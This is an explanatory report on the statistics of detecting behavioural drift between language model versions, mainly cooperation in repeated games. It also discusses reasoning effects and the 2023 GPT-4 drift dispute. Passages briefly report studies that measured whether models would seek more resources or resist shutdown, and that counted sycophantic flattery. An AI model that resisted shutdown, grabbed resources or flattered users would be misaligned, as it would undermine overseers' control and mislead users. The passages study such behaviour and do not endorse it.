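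A more direct remedy is to leave out Haiku's games against other models and compare it with Opus only on games against the programs. This is possible because Affonso's public data cover each trial separately. Three of the 13 prisoner's dilemma programs are especially useful because their moves don't depend on what the model does. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random, so q is 1, 0 and about 0.5 for every version.

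First-round cooperation rates need no adjustment for the opponent's behaviour, because the opponent has not yet moved. Opus cooperated in every first round. Haiku must have cooperated in about 66 per cent of first rounds to produce its overall rate of 39.8 per cent. The opponents cannot have caused this 34-point difference.

Equalising q also assumes that the conditional rates would stay the same with other opponents. A model might not return an opponent's cooperation if that opponent had defected several rounds earlier. Its measured reciprocation rate would then be lower in a pool with many defectors, even if the model had not changed.

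### Matching size tiers

A comparison between generations should also keep the size tier constant. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 48.8 points more than GPT-5 Nano overall, but there are two ways to divide this difference between generation and size.

| Route from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano | Change of generation | Change of tier |
|---|---|---|
| Through GPT-5 Mini | −44.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Through GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano | −25.4 points | −23.4 points |

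Generation explains 90 per cent of the fall if the move from Mini to Nano is counted in the GPT-5 generation, and about half if it is counted in the GPT-4.1 generation. Both calculations are valid. The move lowered the rate by 23 points in the GPT-4.1 generation but only 5 in the GPT-5 generation, where Mini's rate was already so low that it could hardly fall further. It makes more sense to report the change within each tier, which is 44.0 points for Mini over two steps and 13.6 for Nano over one, than to look for a single generational effect.

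The same problem affects Affonso's chart of changes across generations. The line for Anthropic begins with a 30-point rise from Haiku to the larger models, which is a difference in tier rather than generation.

Tier names are also only a rough guide to size. Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), so a new "Mini" may be larger or smaller than the last one.

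### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval indicates how far chance could have moved a result. To calculate one, researchers start with the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary across separate trials. They divide it by the square root of the number of trials to get the standard error. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average score. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true average.

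Gemini 3 Pro averaged 56.2 per cent over 61 trials with a standard deviation of 35.4, so its standard error is 35.4/√61, or 4.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 35.7 per cent over 56 trials with a standard deviation of 38.8, so its standard error is 5.2. For the difference between two separately measured averages, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as the square root of the sum of the squares:

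√(4.5² + 5.2²) = 6.9 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 13.5, so the fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is 20.5 points, plus or minus about 13.5. The fall probably wasn't due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from 7 points, which few users would notice, to 34. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of versions in Affonso's study.

| Change of version | Change in cooperation rate | 95% margin |
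|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −44.0 points | ±3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash | +48.5 points | ±3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 | −30.7 points | ±10.5 |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 | +25.4 points | ±10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 | −5.3 points | ±12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | +1.9 points | ±9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | +1.1 points | ±11.2 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the changes in the small models, GPT-5.3's fall, or GPT-5.4's recovery. But it is unclear from these data whether GPT-5.4 recovered fully. It might cooperate anywhere from 17 points less than GPT-4.1 to 7 points more.

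A small difference with a wide margin of error is weak evidence of stability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 per cent confidence interval. For both pairs of Claude versions, the bound is about 10 points either way. The data suggest that Claude's cooperation didn't change by more than about 10 points between these versions, but they can't show that it stayed the same.

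These margins may still be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formula can badly understate uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the larger models have only 56 to 90 trials each. The problem is worst for rare events such as forgiveness. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for percentages near 0 or 100, gives a range of 1.2 to 6.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro's forgiveness rate and 2.1 to 7.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The intervals largely overlap, and both include the 3 per cent cut-off that separates Affonso's "grudge-holders" from other reciprocators.

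Testing many pairs also raises the risk of a false alarm. Among 25 models there are 300 possible pairs, and even if all the models behaved identically, about 15 pairs would differ at the usual 5 per cent level. Affonso concentrates on comparisons chosen in advance instead of testing every pair. Another solution is to demand stronger evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares three OpenAI models as conversation partners for people in distress, divides the 5 per cent threshold by three, the number of pairs. The Gemini Pro difference has a probability of about 0.3 per cent under pure chance, so it would pass even if the threshold were divided by ten.

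### Rounds and trials that belong together

All these formulas assume that each data point is independent. Rounds of the same game are not, because an early defection can affect later rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's 61 trials contain 610 rounds. Treating each round as a separate yes-or-no result would give a margin of about 3.9 points for its cooperation rate, but the margin based on whole trials is 8.9 points, so the 610 rounds provide about as much information as 120 independent ones.

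Affonso calls the confidence intervals for the cooperation rates Wilson intervals, but the numbers in the table match the ordinary formula applied to whole trials, which is safer here. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* likewise averages the scores within each conversation, so its 2,100 scored replies count as 210 data points.

Whole trials can also be related. Affonso's trials of each model come from ten cooperation games, and a model that defects in one public goods game may well defect in the others. This similarity multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of trials in each group of related trials, and ρ measures how similar results from the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

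Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from templates, with different names and numbers in each variant. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws of problems was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95 per cent interval contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage.

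The Gemini Pro models have about six trials per game. If ρ were 0.2, the margin on their difference would grow from 13.5 to about 19 points, and the fall of 20.5 would only just be distinguishable from zero. If ρ were 0.3, the margin would be about 21 points, and the interval would include zero. These values of ρ are illustrations, since Affonso does not report it, and the calculation ignores that both versions played the same games.

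Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know how the two versions differ in these ten games can treat the games as fixed. To make a claim about cooperation in general, the researcher has to treat them as a sample of all the games that might have been chosen. Ten is a small sample, and running more trials of the same games does little to make up for that.

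With so few groups, estimating ρ from the new results is also unreliable. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a standard way to allow for grouping, but with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only 85 per cent of the time. Estimating ρ from separate, earlier results worked better, and the intervals then contained the true score between 93 and 98 per cent of the time for the more concentrated tests. A researcher planning a new comparison could estimate ρ this way from Affonso's small models, which have hundreds of trials each.

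### Comparing like with like

Pairing trials gives a smaller margin of error than comparing the two versions' overall averages. The researcher matches each trial of the old version with a trial of the new one in the same game against the same program, then averages the differences between their results. Some combinations of game and program make almost any model cooperate, and others make almost any model defect. This variation widens the margin around each overall average, but subtracting one matched result from the other removes much of it.

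Miller's formula for paired results subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores. If Gemini 3 Pro's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched trials had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on their difference would fall from 13.5 to about 9.6 points. The actual correlation isn't in the published tables, but anyone could calculate it from the public data.

Repeating each game and averaging the results can help further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. In games, prediction noise is the variation in results when a model replays the same game against the same opponent, and data noise comes from the choice of games and opponents.

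Wang's example is a programming test with 164 questions and models that get about half of them right. Without pairing or repetition, two models must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with enough repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Affonso repeated trials only for the small models, so the two kinds of noise cannot be separated for the larger ones.

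Each extra repetition of a question reduces the error by less. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times reduces the variance by half. Repetition can never reduce it by more than two thirds, so after a few repeats the money is better spent on additional games or programs. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make its average scores vary more from question to question.

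### How many trials are enough

Researchers can estimate the number of trials they need before they start. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The two requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, which add up to 2.8. If trial scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, as they roughly do for most of the cooperative models in Affonso's study, each version needs

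2.8² × (35² + 35²) ÷ 10² ≈ 192 independent trials.

| Change to detect | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 48 |
| 10 points | 192 |
| 5 points | 768 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many trials. Pairing the two versions' trials, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, would halve the numbers in the table, and a design effect of 2 would double them.

None of the larger models in Affonso's study had 192 cooperation trials. With the trials available for the two Gemini Pro versions, the standard error of the difference was 6.9 points, so the smallest change the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was 2.8 × 6.9, or about 19 points. It would have detected a real 10-point change only about 30 per cent of the time. Any significant result would also have exaggerated that change, because a difference had to exceed 13.5 points to count as significant.

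In Kaplan's experiments, a small preliminary run suggested that harmful training had made a model 18 points more self-interested, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points. In a larger test with new questions, the estimated change was 12 points. The Gemini fall of 20.5 points could also shrink if someone repeated the test with more trials.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. A trial with Claude Opus 4.6 cost Affonso about 15 cents, so 192 trials with each of two versions at that price would cost about $59. Affonso's whole study cost $1,950.

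Running more trials doesn't reduce errors that affect every trial in the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications when they ignored choices such as the prompt wording and the AI model that scored the answers. Those percentages don't apply to games, where a program can read the move without an AI judge. But a study that uses only one prompt can't measure how much its results depend on the wording, whether it runs 100 trials or 10,000.

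### An audit of twelve open models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured changes between versions on a larger set of tests, using three successive generations from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each of the 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks with each of three prompt templates, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

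These benchmarks are about whether people can rely on a model, not whether players trust each other. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic text, and XSTest covers which requests it should refuse. The audit therefore gives no evidence about cooperation, but its method would work just as well for cooperation rates.

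The study averages each model's score over the three templates, then subtracts the older generation's score from the newer one's to get what it calls the Score Drift Rate. Four families, five benchmarks and two steps between generations give 40 differences. The study averages their absolute values, since rises and falls would otherwise cancel out. For example, Qwen's score on BBQ rose from 40.7 to 65.0 per cent and then dropped to 43.0. Those changes were 24.3 and 22.0 points, but the net gain from the first generation to the third was only 2.3.

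Ignoring direction, the average size of the 40 changes was 8.00 points. If falls were counted as negative, the average would be a gain of only about 2.3 points. Scores fell in 47.5 per cent of cases, so a newer generation was only slightly more likely to do better than worse.

An average of absolute differences is always above zero, even if nothing has changed, so Fan and colleagues needed a baseline. For every family, benchmark and template, they pooled the three generations and calculated the share of correct answers. They then simulated new scores for each generation as if this share were its true ability, and averaged the absolute differences as before. Across 5,000 simulations, the average difference was 2.22 points. The real average was 3.6 times as large, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30 points.

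Changes in model size explain little of this. Gemma grew from 7 to 9 to 12 billion parameters, and Yi also grew at its second step, but the average change across these three steps was 8.54 points, compared with 7.68 in the five steps where size stayed constant. The differences between families were larger. The average change, calculated from the scores in the published table, was 11.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral, so a single figure for drift is a poor guide to what to expect from a particular developer.

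Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated reference treats all the answers as independent, although the models answered the same questions and the templates were related. This could make the reference too high or too low, so they describe the ratio of 3.6 as an effect size and do not claim statistical significance. The figure of 2.22 points also does not measure how much scores vary between runs. The models always gave their most probable answer, so repeating the test would probably have changed very little.

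Another weakness is that four of the five benchmarks were not in their standard form. CrowS-Pairs, for example, normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, but here the model had to choose between them. ToxiGen and XSTest used labels that the researchers derived from simple rules. The models also ran in a compressed form and were limited to 64 tokens per answer. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the one benchmark close to its standard form, fell from 51.3 to 24.7 per cent between its second and third generations. A drop that large could mean that the model became less truthful or that it handled the test format badly, and the total scores are not enough to tell which.

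The audit covers only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, but *The Moving Target* sensibly recommends attaching each score to a specific version and date and testing again after every substantial release. This applies equally to cooperation rates.

### Running the same version twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to test an unchanged version again. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing model tests, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If Gemini 3 Pro played another 61 independent trials, its new cooperation rate would differ from the first by about 5 points on average. The difference would probably be smaller if both runs used the same programs, but measuring how much smaller would require a repeat run.

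Kaplan asked two small open models, and copies of them with additional training, whether they would take more resources or accept being shut down. Every experiment included a null test, in which each model answered every question twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two runs on self-interest typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences largely cancelled out, leaving an average of 0.6. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the 5 per cent false alarm rate expected of a correct method.

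A cooperation study could do the same by running the old version twice and the new version once. If the two old runs differ by 6 points, a 7-point difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the versions differ. A researcher could do a rough version of this test for the small models by splitting Affonso's five trials per combination into two parts and comparing them. The split can show variation between trials but not between days or servers.

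In Kaplan's experiments, the results of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a difference of that size between versions tested on separate instances should not count as drift. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to 9 points in accuracy, even at temperature 0.

The time of the test can matter even more, because a company may update a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares results for ChatGPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025, both from OpenAI's programming interface. The test counts harmful behaviours, such as flattery, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing with a user's delusions. In August the harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as the helpful ones, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the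 two tests, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a general change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing the old and new versions side by side. They run both in the same period, through the same service, with the same prompts and programs, and alternate between them so that any disturbance affects both. Kaplan served each base model and its modified copies from the same server for this reason. If a developer offers dated version names, researchers should use those instead of a general name that may later point to a different model.

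Side-by-side testing is possible only while the old version is available. A team that expects to need a comparison should therefore run the old version again alongside its successor shortly before the developer retires it, and save the individual moves as well as the averages. Fan and colleagues saved only the total number of correct answers for each evaluation, so they could not later match the models' answers question by question.

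## Whether reasoning before answering explains the change

Even when two versions face the same opponents in the same number of trials, they may differ in whether they reason before answering. GPT-4o Mini usually answers directly unless the prompt asks for intermediate steps, while many newer models work through such steps by default. If a newer model cooperates less, the cause may be this reasoning or other changes in its training. The distinction matters to a company using the model because the company can often reduce the reasoning with one setting but cannot undo the training.

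In theory, reasoning before answering could make a model either more or less cooperative. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a model that reasons through the payoffs is more likely to work out that defecting always earns more. In a repeated game, the same reasoning could lead it to cooperate early on by showing that its opponent would retaliate against defection.

### GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reason by default

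Affonso's catalogue lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative models in the study, as non-thinking, but OpenAI's documentation contradicts this. Its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* guide, which covers both models, gives medium as the default reasoning effort. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference, models before GPT-5.1 have no setting that turns reasoning off. Their lowest setting is "minimal", which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes as a way to get faster answers without extensive reasoning.

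Affonso reports the temperature and the output limits but not the reasoning effort. If the study kept the default, both models reasoned at medium effort before every move. In that case, the step from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini, where most of the fall in the Mini tier occurred, combined new training with reasoning before answering.

The default changed again with GPT-5.1, which does not reason unless the developer turns reasoning on. A company that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and did not change the setting would have switched reasoning off, perhaps without noticing. Affonso gives no setting for GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 either, so part of the 25-point gap between them could come from a difference in reasoning settings.

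### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

One way to separate the effects of reasoning and training is to use the same model and change only the prompt. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) did this with GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game. Each of four players contributes either all of their 100 points or none, and every point contributed gives each player half a point.

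When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first had to write out five or six reasoning steps, its cooperation rate dropped by about 60 per cent. With 15 steps, the rate was 33 per cent. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again, which reduced cooperation by 58 per cent.

The model was the same throughout, so a difference in training cannot explain these falls. But the prompts may have done more than make the model reason first, since a request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its self-interest, although the instructions had not told it to pursue this. Writing out the steps may have led the model to adopt a goal as well as work out how to reach it.

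Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. The table also includes a dictator game, which uses 100 points and does not triple the gift.

| Pair, without and with built-in reasoning | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game | Average gift in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50, 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47, 30 points |
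| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49, 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41, 32 points |

In the two dilemmas, cooperation fell by 76 to 98 points in the OpenAI and Google pairs. However, o1 is a separately trained model, not GPT-4o with reasoning switched on, and the models in the Google and DeepSeek pairs were also trained separately. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share their foundations because their release dates are close. Even if that is right, the training that taught one model in each pair to reason could also have changed how it treats other players.

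Of the four comparisons, only the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the same model with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation fell by just 4 and 6 points. A model can also defect without built-in reasoning, as DeepSeek V3 did in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o copies, o1 copies or both, play ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last. A group could gain at most 4,000 points from contributing over the ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o copies gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 copies gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more, but overall cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. The o1 copies earned more than the GPT-4o copies in the same group. Someone who tested o1 only in mixed groups could therefore conclude that it was the better choice,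 even though replacing every GPT-4o with o1 would leave everyone worse off.

### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

People often sustain cooperation by rewarding contributors and punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same option in a 15-round game played by seven copies of a model. Each round, every copy joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then contributed between 0 and 20 tokens to its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. If all seven copies were in one group, a copy got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

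In the group with sanctions, a copy could then spend tokens to reward or punish other members. Either action cost one token. A reward gave the recipient one token, and a punishment took away three. Every copy saw the last five rounds, but the identification numbers changed each round, so no copy could build a reputation under one number.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Rounds in the group with sanctions |
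|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

Each of the four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any reasoning model. People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, but they relied mainly on punishment. Every model used more rewards than punishments.

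Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. But in o3-mini, the only model tested with different amounts of reasoning, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which most contributions were at least 15 tokens but almost a third were 5 or fewer.

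Average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, even though the copies contributed more. Each copy would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Punishments also became more common relative to rewards, which probably explains much of the loss.

Like the other models, those without built-in reasoning had to state their reasoning before their decision, and the prompt included the instruction to "reason deeply" when choosing a group. GPT-4o therefore wrote out its reasoning in this game and never free-rode, whereas written reasoning sharply reduced its cooperation in Li and Shirado's experiment. This is most likely because the games differ. Li and Shirado's game lasted one round, so a selfish player had no reason to contribute. In this game, later rounds and possible rewards could make contributing worthwhile.

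The choice of game matters just as much for Llama 3.3 70B. It contributed 94 per cent of its tokens here, but cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's games.

### The reasons models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' written justifications into 15 types, and a justification could count towards more than one. The next table compares contribution decisions by the four models that sustained cooperation with those by o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed.

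| Type of reason | Models that sustained cooperation | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Maximising payoffs | 84.5% | 50.7% |
| Equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |

The cooperative models mentioned maximising payoffs more often than o1-mini did, and they seem to have expected contributing to increase their own payoffs. In one example, Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. It didn't mention that only a fraction of each token would come back to it, although it did mention hoping for rewards from the others. Some of the cooperation by models without built-in reasoning may therefore come from a miscalculation that a more careful model would avoid.

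The models' written justifications are weaker evidence about what caused their choices. The researchers had already grouped the models by how much they contributed, so it is unsurprising that the model that free-rode most also wrote about free-riding. The models were also prompted to explain their choices, and these explanations may differ from the steps a reasoning model worked through before writing them.

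o1-mini did not always respond to incentives as a careful calculator would. In a single run, the researchers raised the project's multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which made contributing cheaper. o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played both with and without reasoning. The two DeepSeek models differ in training as well as reasoning, as in Li and Shirado's comparison. The margins below use the same formula as the earlier comparisons between versions.

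| Pair | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning | Change and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% | −0.5 ± 4.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% | −2.0 ± 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% | +5.6 ± 4.6 points |

Reasoning before answering is unlikely to lower the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by more than about 5 points. R1, a reasoning model, was slightly more cooperative than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found for the same two models. A study of 41 models also found no credible effect of using thinking variants.

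The setting did change other behaviour. Scores for strategic depth rose with reasoning in all three pairs. In the two pairs that kept the same model, the model also became less forgiving. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after 6.6 per cent of its opponents' defections, down from 11.1 per cent without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share fell from 5.1 to 3.7 per cent.

R1 forgave 22.8 per cent of defections, compared with 8.8 per cent for V3, but returned cooperation slightly less often (50.7 per cent against 54.8). Its higher cooperation rate therefore came from forgiveness. Since reasoning lowered forgiveness in the other two pairs, R1's separate training is a more likely cause of the increase in forgiveness than reasoning.

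Two differences may explain why reasoning mattered so much less here than in Li and Shirado's experiment with GPT-4o. Most of Affonso's games are repeated, so careful thought does not point as clearly towards defection. Affonso also let every model write freely before naming its move. The comparison is therefore between some visible reasoning and much more of it, and it could miss a change that happens as soon as a model writes a few sentences.

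### When the opponent thinks alike

More reasoning can also lead a selfish player to cooperate when it knows that its opponent makes decisions in much the same way. Under evidential decision theory, the player's choice is evidence of what the opponent will do, so mutual cooperation is more likely if the player cooperates. Under causal decision theory, the player should still defect, because neither choice affects the other and defecting earns more whatever the opponent does.

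In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how models respond when told how similar an opponent's decision-making is to their own. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma with instructions to maximise their points. The prompt gave the similarity as a percentage from 0 to 100. If both players cooperated, each earned 2 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0.

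When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it did, six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, went from never cooperating at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose partly at random throughout and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

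A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the player with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average. Defecting earns 1 point, because the opponent defects either way, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. Kundu and colleagues then raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and 10 points, which lowers the threshold to 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and the open model Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at similarities between 10 and 30 per cent, roughly in line with the calculation.

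The models almost always reasoned about their own payoff and rarely about the group's. Most of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from self-interested calculation, which can lead to either choice in this game.

Kundu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for Gemini 3 Flash, using four settings from none to high. It behaved much the same at all four. The main difference was that at low effort it switched from defection to cooperation gradually, over several levels of similarity, while at high effort it switched sharply near the 50 per cent threshold. Greater effort thus made Gemini follow the calculation more consistently, so it cooperated less below the threshold and more above it. Similarly, in the trust games, o3-mini sent little money under a profit-maximising prompt and nearly all of it under a "helpful" one.

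Consistent calculation can still give a bad answer if it starts from a bad assumption. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which give no information about how an opponent will play. The effort test is also small, with one model and ten samples per condition.

### How much of the change reasoning can explain

Reasoning probably explains little of the rise in cooperation among Google's Flash models. Cooperation rose by 20 points from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash and by another 28 to Gemini 3 Flash. Turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its cooperation rate by 2 points. Affonso lists Gemini 3 Flash as non-thinking but doesn't report its reasoning setting, so the model may have reasoned by default, as the small GPT-5 models do. However, Kundu and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning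 made little difference to this model, although they used a different game.

For OpenAI's Mini models, reasoning could explain much more. Cooperation fell by 44.0 points, of which 11.8 came between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, neither of which has built-in reasoning. The other 32.2 points came with GPT-5 Mini, which introduced both reasoning by default and new training. Reasoning can therefore explain at most about 73 per cent of the fall, unless the new training alone would have raised cooperation. In the Nano tier, the whole 13.6-point fall came with the move to GPT-5.

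The real share is probably well below that upper limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the same games as GPT-5 Mini, and reasoning barely changed how often they cooperated. Reasoning had a large effect on GPT-4o, which is closer in origin to GPT-5 Mini, but that was in a one-round game where a selfish player had no reason to contribute. The larger differences between separately trained models, such as GPT-4o and o1, suggest that training a model to reason may change its choices more than the reasoning it does before a particular answer. If so, reducing GPT-5 Mini's reasoning would not return its cooperation to GPT-4o Mini's level.

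Running GPT-5 Mini at minimal and medium effort in Affonso's games would test this directly. If trial scores had a standard deviation of 11 points at medium effort, as in Affonso's study, and 35 at minimal effort, about 27 independent trials per setting would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference. At Affonso's average of 2 cents per OpenAI trial, the test would cost about a dollar. Researchers would have to run it before 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut down both GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

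## How wording, language and scoring can imitate a change

A dispute over GPT-4 in 2023 is an early example of how hard it can be to tell a change in a model from an effect of the test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) replied that neither result showed a loss of ability.

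### Ability, behaviour and scoring

In the first version of the study, all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, chosen to have no factor below 30 so that the models could not recognise them from the last digit. The March version almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and only the usual guess had changed.

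Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from this mixed test. The June version got 99.8 per cent of the composites right but only 2.4 per cent of the primes, because it called nearly every number composite. The March version's 84 per cent, though it looks more like real ability, is not by itself evidence that GPT-4 was checking for factors. The added composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They came from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84 per cent, though the match could be a coincidence.

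The programming result depends even more on the scoring. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for the code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct answers rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. The same replies therefore support either a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18. (With only 50 problems, the rise has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance.)

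Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. Scoring, which turns a reply into a number, is a third possible source of change. GPT-4's ability to write correct code did not fall, but its behaviour changed, and a strict scoring rule counted the new behaviour as failure. In another test, the share of replies scored as following an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

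Scoring can also make a model appear to improve. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent, partly because the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the software could not read.

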